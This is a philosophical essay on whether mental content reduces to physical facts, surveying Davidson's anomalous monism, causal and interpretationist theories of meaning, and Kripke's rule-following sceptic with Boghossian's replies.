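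If a decision causes a hand to move, the second principle requires a strict law that covers the decision and the movement. The third seems to rule one out. Davidson resolves this by holding that laws apply to events only under certain descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the example of a bomb that destroys a bridge. If the explosion was the day's most newsworthy event, then the day's most newsworthy event destroyed the bridge. But no law of nature connects newsworthy events with collapsing bridges. The relevant law concerns explosives and steel.

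So a strict law can cover the decision without mentioning decisions. Davidson thinks only physics could provide strict laws, because too many non-mental things affect what happens in our minds. A strict law that covers the decision must therefore be a physical law, and it can apply to the decision only if the decision has a physical description. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so the decision is a physical event.

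Davidson called this position *anomalous monism*. It is monism because there is only one kind of event, and anomalous because mental events, described as mental, fall under no strict laws. Other philosophers who identified the mind with the brain expected scientists to find laws of the form "Whenever someone is in pain, her brain is in state B", and took such laws to be the only possible evidence for the identity. Davidson instead used the absence of such laws as a premise in his argument for the identity. His argument concerns particular events, so it allows us to know that someone's decision was a physical event without knowing which one.

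Critics have objected that on this view a decision moves the hand only because of its physical properties, so what the person decided to do makes no difference. Davidson would answer that events cause other events however we describe them. That is right about causes, but it doesn't settle whether the content of the decision mattered.

### Could there be a strict law about belief?

Anomalous monism depends on the claim that no strict law links the mental and the physical. Davidson gives reasons for this claim but says that nothing he can offer "deserves to be called a proof".

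Davidson starts with attempts to define belief in terms of behaviour. If a man answers "Yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars, this shows that he believes it only if he understands English, heard the question and meant to answer it. Once we add these conditions we need others, such as that he wasn't joking, and they keep referring to the mind. Similarly, the rule that people who think it is raining take umbrellas has exceptions, and to deal with them we have to say more about what people want, notice and remember. By contrast, we can deal with exceptions to the rule that water boils at 100 degrees by adding a condition about air pressure, which is physical.

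Davidson's main reason concerns rationality. Every system of description has principles that we do not give up because of a single awkward result. In measuring length, one such principle is that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If our measurements suggest otherwise, we suspect that a rod has stretched or that the test is faulty, because without this principle we could not assign lengths at all. He thinks the corresponding principles for belief are the norms of rationality. We cannot credit a person with beliefs unless they mostly fit together and mostly make sense of what she does. Physics has nothing that corresponds to this requirement.

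Suppose scientists report a strict law that anyone whose brain is in state B believes it is raining. They then find Ann's brain in state B while she is hanging out her washing and sincerely telling her neighbour that the day is dry. The law implies that she believes it is raining, but by our ordinary standards for belief she doesn't, and the law has an exception. Davidson holds that if we go by her brain state instead of these standards, we are no longer talking about belief.

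The weak point is the assumption that a case like Ann's could arise. If state B occurred only in people whose other thoughts and actions fitted a belief in rain, the law and the norms would never conflict. They would still be different standards, but different standards can agree in every case, as they do in elementary logic. An argument is valid if its premises guarantee its conclusion, so validity is a standard of good reasoning. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that the valid arguments of elementary logic are exactly those we can derive by certain formal rules, which concern only the shapes of formulas.

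Davidson uses a theorem of Alfred Tarski's to illustrate how mental kinds could fail to reduce to physical ones. Tarski proved that in a consistent language with enough arithmetic, no formal description picks out all and only the true sentences, although we can describe each of them by its form. Davidson suggests that physics may similarly be able to describe each mental event, even if no physical description fits all the events of one mental kind as a matter of law. But he warns against pressing the analogy, because he has no proof like Tarski's. He also allows that some physical description might happen to fit exactly the events of one mental kind. If people make only finitely many decisions in all of history, a long enough list of physical events would include all of those decisions and nothing else. The list would not be a law, because it would give us no reason to expect anything about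 a decision that was not on it.

Other philosophers, including Jaegwon Kim, have tried to supply what is missing. Kim starts with the rational requirement that anyone who believes *p*, and believes that *p* entails *q*, should believe *q*. He takes this to be a necessary truth. If strict laws matched these beliefs with brain states, we could derive the connection between the beliefs from a physical law about the brain states. But physical laws could have been different, so the rational connection could have been different too. To avoid this result, Kim says, we must reject the laws that match beliefs with brain states.

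The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Kim needs a strict law about what people *do* believe, not only about what they should believe, and Davidson denies that there are any such laws. A simpler difficulty is that a necessary truth can follow from premises that could have been false. "It is raining or it is not raining" follows from "It is raining", but its truth does not depend on the weather.

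John McDowell argued instead that nobody could fully write down what rationality requires, since our grasp of it can always improve. He may well be right, but a law linking brains and beliefs would describe how people actually think, which is often not how they should. Neither holism nor indeterminacy is enough by itself to rule out such laws, as Davidson agrees. Physical theories are also holistic, and if several interpretations of a person were equally good, each could have its own set of laws.

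Davidson also accepts supervenience, which limits what his conclusion shows. If Ann believes that it is raining, and *P* is the complete physical state of her and her surroundings at the time, then supervenience implies that anyone in *P* believes that it is raining, without exception. Some critics have concluded that Davidson contradicts himself. He could reply that this is not a law in his sense, because laws can be confirmed from their instances and *P* is so detailed that it will probably never occur twice. The reply seems fair, but it means that physical facts could settle everything that anyone believes even if there are no psychophysical laws. Davidson does give us good reason to doubt that everyone who believes that it is raining shares some manageable physical description.

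### What irreducibility implies

Quine and Fodor would both have been uncomfortable with Davidson's position, for opposite reasons. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano held that nothing physical has the kind of aboutness that thoughts have. Quine took up a version of this claim, that we cannot define talk of belief and meaning in physical terms. He said one could conclude from it either that we need an independent science of the mind or that talk of belief has no scientific basis. He drew the second conclusion, though he thought we could not do without such talk in daily life. Fodor, who was sure that beliefs are real, inferred that aboutness must be "really something else" and tried to find out what.

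Quine and Fodor both assumed that a respectable fact must be reducible to physical facts. Davidson rejects this assumption. He says that physics must cover every event, because that is its aim, but need not contain every useful way of describing events. Quine later agreed with Davidson that mental events are physical events, so it is unclear how much he still objected to beliefs, apart from their being unsuitable for exact science.

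Fodor's demand still has some merit. Boghossian asks how there could be a necessary connection between a certain arrangement of molecules and believing that Lully was a better composer than Purcell. If the molecules guarantee the belief, we would like to understand how, and an account of content in physical terms would explain it. Such an account must give a sufficient condition for a state to have a certain content, without using words like "means", "believes" or "refers", but it need not list every way of having a belief about Lully.

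### A cow mistaken for a horse

Attempts to reduce meaning to physical facts usually start from the idea that thoughts carry information about their causes. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. Suppose that a certain symbol, HORSE, occurs in someone's brain when she thinks about horses. The simplest theory is that HORSE means *horse* because it is a law that horses cause HORSE.

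In fog, she sees a cow that looks like a horse, and HORSE occurs. We would say she has mistaken a cow for a horse. But if cows in fog cause HORSE as reliably as horses do, the theory implies that HORSE means *horse or cow in fog*. The animal fits that meaning, so she has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to anything else that causes the symbol, so on this theory nobody can ever be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theory gives the symbol a disjunctive ("this or that") meaning when its real meaning is simple. The unwanted causes don't have to involve error. A thought about cows may lead her to think about horses, but HORSE does not therefore mean *horse or thought about a cow*.

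In 1981 Fred Dretske tried to solve the problem by distinguishing the period when someone learns a concept from the period when she later uses it. While a child is learning HORSE, adults correct her until only horses produce it. He held that whatever produces the concept at the end of this training fixes its meaning, so she makes a mistake if a cow produces it later. Fodor objected that a cow in fog would also have produced HORSE during the training if she had seen one, and a theory based on laws has to count what would have happened as well as what did.

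Dretske later relied on functions, as Ruth Millikan had done in 1984. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived and had offspring. A heart that stops pumping fails to perform its function. If HORSE has the function of responding to horses, it also fails when it responds to a cow.

Boghossian thinks this approach fails, largely for reasons Fodor had given. Natural selection does not always favour true beliefs, and it may sometimes have favoured mechanisms that hide the truth. Functions are also indefinite where the theory most needs them to be definite. A frog snaps equally at flies and at lead pellets flicked past it, so its visual system may have evolved to detect flies or to detect small dark moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved these were nearly always the same, so either function would explain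 why the frogs did well. Finally, a thought about cows can lead to a thought about horses when no horse is present, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

Millikan addresses some of this by looking at how an animal uses a signal rather than at what normally produces it. The frog's signal sets off a snap of the tongue, and in the past this helped frogs only when there was food in front of them. So the signal means, roughly, that there is food there, and it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet. This gives a definite result for frogs even if the signal does not normally occur in response to food. The account is harder to extend to a belief about Lully and Purcell, because the truth or falsity of such a belief has presumably never helped anyone's ancestors to survive. Millikan thinks that new thoughts can inherit functions from the older mechanisms that produce them, but the details are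 difficult and the frog example does little to clarify them.

Fodor's own solution was *asymmetric dependence*. Cows cause HORSE only because they look like horses and horses cause HORSE. If horses stopped causing it, cows would stop too. But horses would still cause HORSE if cows stopped causing it, for example because the fog lifted or the thinker learned to look for udders. On this account, HORSE means *horse* because its other causes depend on horses causing it.

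One might object that horses cause HORSE only by way of images on the retina, so HORSE should mean a certain kind of image. Fodor replied that no single kind of image is involved. Someone can recognise a horse from its smell, the sound of its hooves or a glimpse of its tail, and with enough background knowledge she could infer from almost anything that a horse was nearby.

Boghossian turns this reply against Fodor. He argues that Fodor's account requires some possible situation, however remote, in which only horses cause HORSE. But if background beliefs can lead someone from almost any evidence to the thought of a horse, they can also lead her from things that are not horses to that thought. In Boghossian's example, a person sees a bird called a currawong and takes it for a magpie. Perhaps he thinks there are no currawongs in Australia, or perhaps he trusts the Pope on all subjects and the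 Pope has said that the bird is a magpie. To describe a situation in which only magpies could make him think of magpies, we would have to exclude every belief that might mislead him. There is no end to such beliefs, and we can't exclude them in purely physical terms unless we already know what makes a physical state the belief that it is.

Boghossian has a further objection, based on Putnam's planet with a liquid, XYZ, that is not water. On Fodor's account, "water" means H₂O and not XYZ because making H₂O the only cause of "water" would take a smaller change in the world than making XYZ the only cause. Fodor's reason was that the second change would also require changing people's intention to use the word for the same stuff as the samples around them. Boghossian points out that Fodor cannot count changes in intentions when he measures the size of a change, because intentions have content,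 which is what he is trying to explain. He can count only physical changes. Suppose that a tiny alteration to the human nose would make XYZ stink unmistakably, whereas recognising H₂O without fail would require enormous alterations. Then the smaller physical change might be the one that left XYZ as the only cause, and Fodor's theory would give "water" the wrong meaning.

These objections seem to me to seriously weaken any theory that identifies a symbol's meaning as whatever causes it in circumstances where nothing else could. Boghossian also argues that even if there were such circumstances, we could never be sure that we had found them. This argument matters less, since the circumstances could exist even if we were unable to recognise them.

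### Interpretation without an interpreter

Boghossian suspects that any physical account of content would have to be a causal theory of roughly this sort. David Lewis's 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation" suggests another possibility. Lewis supposes that we know all the physical facts about a person, Karl, and asks which complete assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings fits them best, instead of looking for the meaning of one symbol at a time. Davidson's interpreter already knew which sentences the speaker held true, but Lewis's has to work that out as well. There need not actually be an interpreter, because Lewis is asking what the physical facts determine, not how anyone would find it out.

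According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's main requirements are that an interpretation attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given his life and evidence, and that these give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis also requires that Karl generally be willing to assert only what he thinks very probably true, and that the meanings of his sentences follow in a simple way from the meanings of their parts. Lewis thought Davidson had put too much weight on language, and that an interpreter should settle Karl's beliefs and desires first.

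In the example of the cow in the fog, Karl sees the cow, fetches a saddle, walks up to the animal and jumps when it moos. This makes sense if he believes it is a horse and wants to ride it. If he believes only that it is a horse or a cow, it is hard to explain why he brings the saddle or why the moo surprises him. So the correct interpretation is that he mistakes the cow for a horse, and we can reach it without finding circumstances in which only horses would cause that belief.

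Someone could still save the other interpretation by giving Karl peculiar desires and expectations to match. Lewis would reply that Karl ought not to want or expect these things, and he later added that interpretations should favour eligible properties. Robert Williams develops this approach further in a 2020 book, arguing that the right interpretation is the one that makes a person as reasonable as possible. Being reasonable takes more than consistency, since a man who consistently expected the sun to turn green next Tuesday would not be reasonable. Williams also uses biological functions to fix what perceptions and intentions are about, which gives the interpretation of beliefs a starting point.

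Whether this is a reduction depends on how we understand words like "ought" and "reasonable". These words are not about meaning, so Lewis and Williams do not obviously argue in a circle, but they are not words of physics either. Still, Davidson thought that the norms of rationality kept facts about belief separate from physical facts, whereas on Lewis's account those norms connect the two. What Karl believes and wants follows from all the physical facts about him, together with what it is reasonable to believe and want in his position. This requires no law matching each belief with a brain state, and it would give us at least the outline of an answer to Boghossian's question about the molecules and Lully.

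The outline assumes that one interpretation comes out best. Lewis allowed that there might be ties over matters such as whether a word refers to rabbits or rabbit stages, but he did not believe that two *radically* different interpretations could both satisfy all his requirements perfectly. If someone produced a pair that did, he said, this would show only that we had not yet found all the requirements. Lewis expressed this confidence without arguing for it, and Quine would not have shared it. However, nobody has produced such a pair for a whole human life.

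### Realism without reduction

If every attempt at reduction fails, a realist about content can still adopt Boghossian's robust realism and treat facts about content as facts of their own kind. Davidson was also a realist who rejected reduction, but he explained how mental events fit into the physical world by identifying them with physical events. A robust realist can accept that identity but must still explain how the *contents* of those events relate to anything physical.

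This is hard to answer because Boghossian himself holds that without a physical theory of content, it would be "hopelessly mysterious" for contents to supervene on physical facts. But we can also argue for supervenience from the fact that beliefs have effects, so Littlejohn suggests that Boghossian's arguments might show that a physicalist view of content is unsatisfying without showing that it is false. Similarly, people had good reason to think that a gas's temperature depended on something about the gas long before they knew that this was the motion of its molecules.

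A robust realist could use the same point to accept a dependence that nobody can yet explain. But he would be accepting it for every thought anyone has, without an account of what gives a state one content rather than another. Kripke's Wittgenstein thought such a state would be queer.

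## What fact makes it true that someone means addition by "plus"?

In his 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, Saul Kripke imagined someone, here called Ida, who has done many sums but none with a number as large as 57. A friend asks her what 68 plus 57 is, and she works it out and says 125. A sceptic then tells her that she should have said 5. He agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but claims that Ida has always used "plus" for a function he calls *quus* rather than for addition. Quus gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5.

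| Question | Right answer if "plus" means addition | Right answer if "plus" means quus |
|---|---|---|
| What is 12 plus 10? | 22 | 22 |
| What is 56 plus 56? | 112 | 112 |
| What is 68 plus 57? | 125 | 5 |

Kripke admits that the sceptic's claim is wild, but it doesn't contradict itself. So if it is false, some fact about Ida must make it false, and the sceptic challenges her to say which. Her past answers can't be that fact, since they all fit both functions. The choice of 57 doesn't matter, because everyone has done only finitely many sums, and their past answers therefore fit infinitely many functions besides addition.

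The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which Ida's answer could be correct. It is correct arithmetically, because 125 is the sum of the two numbers. It is also the correct reply to her friend's words, provided that she means addition by "plus". The sceptic accepts the arithmetic but disputes that she means addition. He grants her a perfect memory of everything she has ever done or thought. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, takes this to show that the question is what makes her answer correct, not how she knows that it is. If she has all the facts and none of them favours addition, then there is no fact that she means addition.

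Kripke's sceptic lets Ida cite anything about her behaviour, her brain or her private thoughts. His argument therefore avoids an objection that critics could make to Quine's, that it considers only observable behaviour and leaves out the facts that matter. The sceptic's challenge also applies outside arithmetic. He could suggest that by "green" Ida has always meant *grue*, Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green until a certain date and blue afterwards.

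According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke endorsed neither the sceptic's argument nor the response he found in Wittgenstein, which tries to make sense of talk about meaning without facts about meaning. Section 201 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* states the paradox that no rule could determine what to do, because any action can be made to accord with the rule on some interpretation. Kripke thought this was the book's central problem. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker replied in 1984 that Wittgenstein thought throughout his life that philosophical scepticism was nonsense, and would hardly have built his main work around it. In their view, he stated the paradox to expose the mistake of supposing that understanding a rule always requires interpreting it.

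### Rules, feelings and senses

Ida will probably say that she learned a rule, not a list of answers. To add two numbers, she counts out a heap of marbles for each, pushes the heaps together and counts the lot. With 68 marbles in one heap and 57 in the other, she gets 125. But the sceptic can ask whether by "count" she has perhaps always meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. If she gives a further rule for "count", he will ask about the words in that rule. At some point she has to use words for which she has no rule, and she still needs to say what gives those words their meaning.

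Even if Ida had an intention in mind and not a set of words, that intention has content, and the sceptic can ask what makes it an intention about addition and not quus. Colin McGinn objected that Kripke never shows how to extend the argument from words to thoughts. Boghossian replies that the extension needs only one modest assumption, that when Ida has a thought, some state or event in her has its content. We can then ask what gives that state or event its content, even if it is nothing like a sentence.

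For the same reason, Boghossian thinks it misleading to call this a problem about following rules. A chess player who castles correctly has to see where the pieces are and know what the rule permits there. He acts on thoughts about the rule and the board, so rule-following can't explain how thoughts get their content.

Ida can't answer the sceptic by pointing out that addition is simpler than quus. We often prefer the simpler of two hypotheses when we assume that there is a fact for them to be about, but the sceptic denies that there is one here. Lewis's appeal to eligible properties escapes this objection, because he holds that eligibility helps to *make* an interpretation right and is not merely evidence that it is.

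Another suggestion is that meaning addition is an experience with a distinctive feel. Suppose Ida feels a faint tingle whenever she uses "plus". The tingle doesn't determine how she should answer "68 plus 57", so it could accompany the answer 5 as well as 125. A mental image seems more promising because it is an image of something. To decide whether a leaf is green, Ida might compare it with an imagined green patch. But she would need to know in what respect the leaf has to match the patch, and until the date in Goodman's definition of "grue", a green patch is as good a sample of grue as of green.

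Gottlob Frege held that words express *senses*, abstract objects that exist whether or not anyone thinks of them and that different people can grasp. This may explain how two people can mean the same thing by a word. The sense of "plus" would determine the answer to every sum, and nobody could reinterpret it, because it isn't a sign. But the sceptic can still ask what fact about Ida makes it true that she has grasped the sense of "plus" and not the sense of "quus", and the existence of senses doesn't answer that question.

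### What Ida would have said

A better answer is that if the friend had asked her last week, she would have said 125. She was *disposed* to say it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On the simplest theory of this kind, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to answer questions of the form "What is *x* plus *y*?" with the sum. Ida's dispositions cover questions she has never been asked, so the theory rules out quus as Kripke first defined it.

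Boghossian points out that theories on which "horse" gets its meaning from what causes people to use it are dispositional theories, because they appeal to what a person is disposed to apply the word to. If Kripke's objections work against dispositional theories in general, they also work against the most popular attempts to find a physical basis for content. His three objections concern finitude, error and normativity.

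### Sums too long to finish

Some numbers are so long that Ida would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can therefore suggest that she means a new function by "plus", *skaddition*, which is the same as addition for all numbers small enough for her to be disposed to add, and gives 5 for the rest. All her dispositions fit skaddition as well as they fit addition.

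One could reply that she *would* give the sum of any two numbers if she had a long enough life and a big enough brain. Kripke objects that we have no idea what someone would do if we stuffed her head with extra brain matter. She might go mad, or start giving answers like 5. We could add the condition that she still carries out her intention to add, but then we would be assuming the intention we are trying to explain.

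Fodor thought that Kripke was asking for too much. Physicists know that if there were ideal gases, their volume would vary inversely with pressure, and they know this without knowing everything else that would be true if there were such gases. Boghossian agrees, but adds that we can't idealise however we like. If a tortoise were much bigger and faster it would overtake a hare, yet tortoises don't have the ability to overtake hares. Nobody has a general account of which idealisations are legitimate. Boghossian concludes that Kripke has to show that the idealisations the dispositional theory needs are illegitimate, and that Kripke hasn't shown this.

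Jared Warren (2018) is one of the philosophers who have defended dispositions against the sceptic. A defender can say more about the idealisation by looking at how people add long numbers. To add 68 and 57, Ida adds 8 and 7, writes 5 and carries 1. Then she adds 6, 5 and the carried 1, and writes 12. She deals with only one column at a time. There are a hundred possible pairs of digits, each with or without a 1 to carry, so two hundred dispositions cover every column she could meet. Together with a disposition to move one place to the left, they fix an answer to every sum, however long.

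Death may prevent Ida from showing a disposition to deal with the trillionth column without depriving her of it, just as a fragile glass is still fragile when we wrap it in blankets. So the sceptic can't conclude that she lacks the disposition just because she will be dead. To give the answer that skaddition requires, she would have to treat some distant column differently from columns just like it that she can already do. That makes this idealisation much less arbitrary than the one about the tortoise.

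I think this largely answers the objection from finitude, at least for written sums, but it leaves a good deal to explain. The method operates on numerals, and we still need to know why Ida's numerals stand for numbers. She also sometimes forgets to carry, so she doesn't always follow the method.

### Disposed to get it wrong

The second objection concerns people who are disposed to make mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who regularly answers "10" to "6 + 5", "11" to "6 + 6" and "12" to "6 + 7". We would ordinarily say that she means addition but is bad at adding to 6. The simple dispositional theory implies that she means some other function and always gets it right. This is the disjunction problem again, as in the example of the cow in the fog.

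On a better theory, only some of a person's dispositions fix what she means. The theory has to specify which ones without relying on facts about meaning.

Crispin Wright defended the proposal in 1980, though he seems to have given it up later, that a speaker goes wrong when her dispositions disagree with those of her community. This deals with the woman who can't add to 6, but people tend to make the same mistakes. Boghossian remarks that if a cow on a dark night would fool one person into calling it a horse, it would fool seventeen thousand people just like him. The proposal would then imply that by "horse" they all mean horses and certain cows. Simon Blackburn also objects that a community's dispositions are as finite as an individual's, so appealing to the community doesn't rule out skaddition.

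A person's own dispositions may be enough if we include her dispositions to correct herself. Suppose the woman says that 6 plus 5 is 10, then lays out some marbles, counts 11 and says, "No, I was wrong." She uses counting to check her quick answers, not the other way around, so her first answer is a mistake by a standard she applies herself.

But people can also change a right answer to a wrong one. If a teacher she trusts insisted that 6 plus 6 is 11, she might give up 12. The theory has to explain why the marbles serve as a check on her answer while the teacher interferes with it, without assuming that the teacher is wrong about addition. Boghossian's currawong example raised the same difficulty, since nobody can list in physical terms all the beliefs that might lead someone to make a mistake.

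Lewis's approach seems better here, because it interprets everything a person thinks and does together. Suppose Ida is buying one biscuit each for 68 children and 57 adults. She asks herself what 68 plus 57 is, and buys 125. If "plus" meant quus to her, we would have to explain why she asked herself that question, since its answer would have nothing to do with how many people she had to feed. Interpreting her as meaning addition makes sense of what she does, and would still do so if she forgot to carry and bought 115. But this account no longer relies on dispositions alone, since it also needs a judgement about what it is reasonable for someone to think and want.

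### What she will say and what she should say

Kripke thought nearly all the objections to the dispositional account are versions of one objection. A disposition is a fact about what Ida *will* say. But if she means addition by "plus", she *should* say 125, whether or not she will. Kripke called the relation between meaning and future action "normative, not descriptive". How strong the objection is depends on what "should" means here.

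McGinn took Kripke's claim that meaning is normative to mean that a speaker should go on using a word with the meaning she gave it earlier. A dispositional theory could easily meet that requirement, since we can always ask whether someone's dispositions have changed. Boghossian argues that Kripke must have meant a relation between meaning and use at a single time. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to everything else. Any meaningful word has conditions for correct use, and a theory of meaning has to explain how it comes to have them.

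Hardly anyone disputes that words have conditions of correct use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a stronger claim, which many readers find in Kripke, that meaning something by a word places speakers under an obligation regardless of what they want. Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss accept the first claim but deny that any such obligation follows from it.

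Boghossian (2003), in *The Normativity of Content*, came to the same view about language. Suppose Ida means addition by "plus", knows that the answer is 125, and says "130" to tease her brother. She has said something false on purpose, but she still means addition by "plus". If she wants to tell the truth, she should say 125. But any fact can give rise to an "ought" that depends on what someone wants. Allan Gibbard observed that whether we ought to go for a walk can depend on the weather, which doesn't make the weather normative in any interesting sense.

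Boghossian thinks that belief is different. In an example he takes from Gibbard, one ought to believe that George Mallory reached the summit of Everest only if he did reach it, and this "ought" doesn't depend on what one wants. This doesn't mean that people ought to believe every truth, because nobody could. Boghossian holds that you don't understand what it is to believe something unless you understand that you ought to believe it only if it is true. But he is unsure whether this is a fact about content or only about belief. I think the latter is more likely, because someone can wish that Mallory had reached the summit, or imagine that he did, without making a mistake if he didn't, even though what she wishes or imagines has the same content as the belief.

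If Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss are right, Kripke's third objection adds little to the first two. A theory that picked out the right dispositions would already divide Ida's answers into correct and incorrect ones, leaving no further obligation to explain. Blackburn disagrees. He thinks dispositions can determine *which* function Ida means but cannot explain what it is for her to be faithful to it. Boghossian wonders what an account based on dispositions would leave out. The relevant dispositions may be those Ida has when her mind is working properly, and we may be able to say what that involves without mentioning meaning. We would then have described how she would ideally answer, which is close to describing how she should answer.

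However, Kripke may also have been making a point about Ida's reasons. When she says "125", she takes herself to have a reason to say it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some interpreters, including Martin Kusch, take Kripke to require that whatever makes it true that she means addition should also guide her and justify her answer. A disposition doesn't seem to do that, since being disposed to sneeze gives nobody a reason to sneeze. This objection doesn't assume that meaning creates obligations, so denying that it does doesn't answer the objection.

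But if every step needs a rule to justify it, we again have to ask what Ida means by "count". Hannah Ginsborg suggests that one kind of normativity is more basic than rules. A child who hears "2, 4, 6, 8" and says "10" may feel that 10 is the right way to go on without first having a rule in mind. On this view, Ida's answer needn't feel arbitrary to her even though no rule justifies it.

Ginsborg's account is a believable description of what it is like to carry on with something familiar, and it stops the regress of rules, but it doesn't distinguish addition from quus. A woman who used "plus" for quus could feel just as strongly that 5 was the right way to go on from her earlier answers. To explain why she means something different from a woman who means addition, we would have to add that she is disposed to say 5 and the other woman 125. Ginsborg does defend a dispositional view, but she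 then has to deal with finitude and error, like everyone else who defends one.

### A state that covers every sum

Kripke also considers the suggestion that meaning addition is a *primitive* state, which does not consist in dispositions, feelings or anything else. He grants that this suggestion "may in a sense be irrefutable" but calls it desperate, since it leaves the state "completely mysterious". The state would have to settle the right answer to every sum, although Ida's mind is finite and she has not thought about every sum in advance. She would also have to know about the state in some unusual way, because she is sure that she means addition without having studied her own behaviour, and the state has no special feel by which she could recognise it.

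The word "queer" comes from section 195 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein discusses the idea that when we grasp a rule, all its future uses are "in a queer way" already present. He thought this idea was tempting but did not accept it. Philosophers who call Kripke's objection "the argument from queerness" also have Mackie in mind. Mackie argued that objective moral values would be utterly unlike anything else in the world, and that we would need a special faculty to detect them. Kripke makes two similar complaints, one about what sort of thing the state would be and the other about how anyone could know about it.

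Boghossian thinks Kripke chose a poor version of the view to attack. It is implausible that each word has its own primitive state. Ida's word "plus" presumably gets its meaning from the beliefs and intentions with which she uses it, and philosophers such as Paul Grice have tried to explain how. But the content of those beliefs and intentions may be primitive.

As for knowledge, Boghossian points out that nobody, whatever their view of content, has a satisfactory explanation of how we know our own thoughts. He adds that a state can lack a special feel and still be open to introspection. For example, when a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit switches from one to the other, people know at once which they are seeing, although the lines look the same. He also thinks the problem is worse for someone who believes meanings are dispositions. We don't observe our own dispositions by looking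 inwards, so Ida would apparently have to infer what she means, which is hard to believe.

Boghossian replies to the complaint about finitude that Kripke has only repeated the sceptic's question. We knew from the start that meaning addition settles the answers to infinitely many sums. Kripke needs a further argument to show that no state could do this, and he doesn't give one.

This seems right. A stone's mass settles how much it would accelerate under any of endlessly many forces, nearly all of which will never act on it, and nobody finds mass queer. But mass settles what the stone *would* do, and a stone can't accelerate by mistake, whereas what Ida means settles what it would be *correct* for her to say. So if a state of meaning is queer, it is because of its connection with correctness, not the number of cases it covers.

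How strange that connection is depends on how the dispute about normativity is resolved. If meaning addition obliged Ida to say "125" whatever she wanted, it would be much like the values that Mackie found incredible, which were meant to give people reasons regardless of their desires. If it only makes "125" a true answer and "5" a false one, it is much less like them. An explanation of how a mental state can be true or false would still be welcome, but the lack of one is not a special reason to think such states are impossible.

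### Taking correctness for granted

Several philosophers accept that we cannot explain meaning in other terms but think we can say more about it than that it is primitive. John McDowell reads Wittgenstein as warning us not to look for a more basic level of facts at which no use of a word is correct or incorrect. He nevertheless holds that words can have meanings only where people share a practice of using them. Boghossian asks what supports this requirement. It would follow if correct use were defined as agreement with other people, but McDowell rejects that definition. The idea of meaning alone doesn't obviously prevent a castaway who has never met anyone from meaning something by the marks he makes on a tree.

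Wright thinks that insisting on facts about meaning does not explain how Ida can know what she means so easily, which is the hardest part of the problem. He agrees that there is a fact about what she means, but suggests that her own judgement helps to make it a fact. Fashion is a clear example. A coat is fashionable because suitably placed people judge that it is, and they are not detecting a feature it would have had anyway. A similar view of colour would say that a thing is blue if and only if a certain sort of observer would judge it to be blue in certain conditions. To show that such judgements *make* things blue, we must be able to specify the observer and the conditions without relying on facts about which things are blue.

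Boghossian argues that an account of content cannot meet this requirement. Suppose that Ida means addition because, in good conditions, she would judge that she means addition. That judgement helps settle what she means only if it is about addition, not quus. But then it already has a content, which also needs explaining. If another judgement gives it that content, we can ask the same question about that other judgement, and so on. This is a decisive objection to the view that *all* content depends on our judgements. Wright could still say that the meanings of Ida's words depend on her judgements if he took the content of her thoughts for granted, but the sceptic was asking about thoughts too.

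That leaves the robust realism Boghossian prefers, which he reaches mainly by eliminating the alternatives. He says that its greatest difficulty may eventually defeat it. The difficulty is similar to the one critics found in Davidson's view. When a man reaches for his glass because he believes there is wine in it, physics should in principle be able to explain the movement of his arm. Boghossian does not see how an irreducible content could help to cause the movement unless the physical explanation were incomplete. We could avoid the difficulty by denying that the man's belief has any content, but then we could no longer say that he reached for the glass because he believed there was wine in it.

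## Does it follow that nothing has content, or that talk of content states no facts?

Some philosophers would give up the claim that the man reached for his glass because he believed there was wine in it. In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), Paul Churchland argued that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory of why people act as they do, which philosophers call folk psychology, and that the theory is probably false. Chemists once thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, but they concluded that there was no phlogiston when they understood the role of oxygen. Churchland expected neuroscientists to reach a similar conclusion about beliefs. This view, eliminativism, leads naturally to an error theory of content. "Arabella believes that the cat is crying" is meant to describe a state of Arabella's, but according to the eliminativist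 she is in no such state.

Churchland complained that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness, that it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and that it shows little sign of fitting with the rest of science. The first complaint is weak, since a theory of why people act need not explain why they sleep. The second may only show that the theory already worked quite well. Fodor stressed how well it works. If a friend says on Monday that she will be at the station at noon on Friday, we can predict where her body will be four days later, which no neuroscientist could do by examining her brain. The third complaint is more serious, but Davidson accepted that beliefs do not reduce to anything in physics and still thought them real.

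Some defenders of belief reply that science cannot refute folk psychology because it is not a theory. Wright thinks this reply helps the eliminativist. If talk of beliefs describes the real causes of behaviour, it risks refutation as any theory does. Otherwise, it is hard to see what real thing it describes, although it certainly offers explanations. A realist should probably accept the risk, because a theory that science could refute may still be true.

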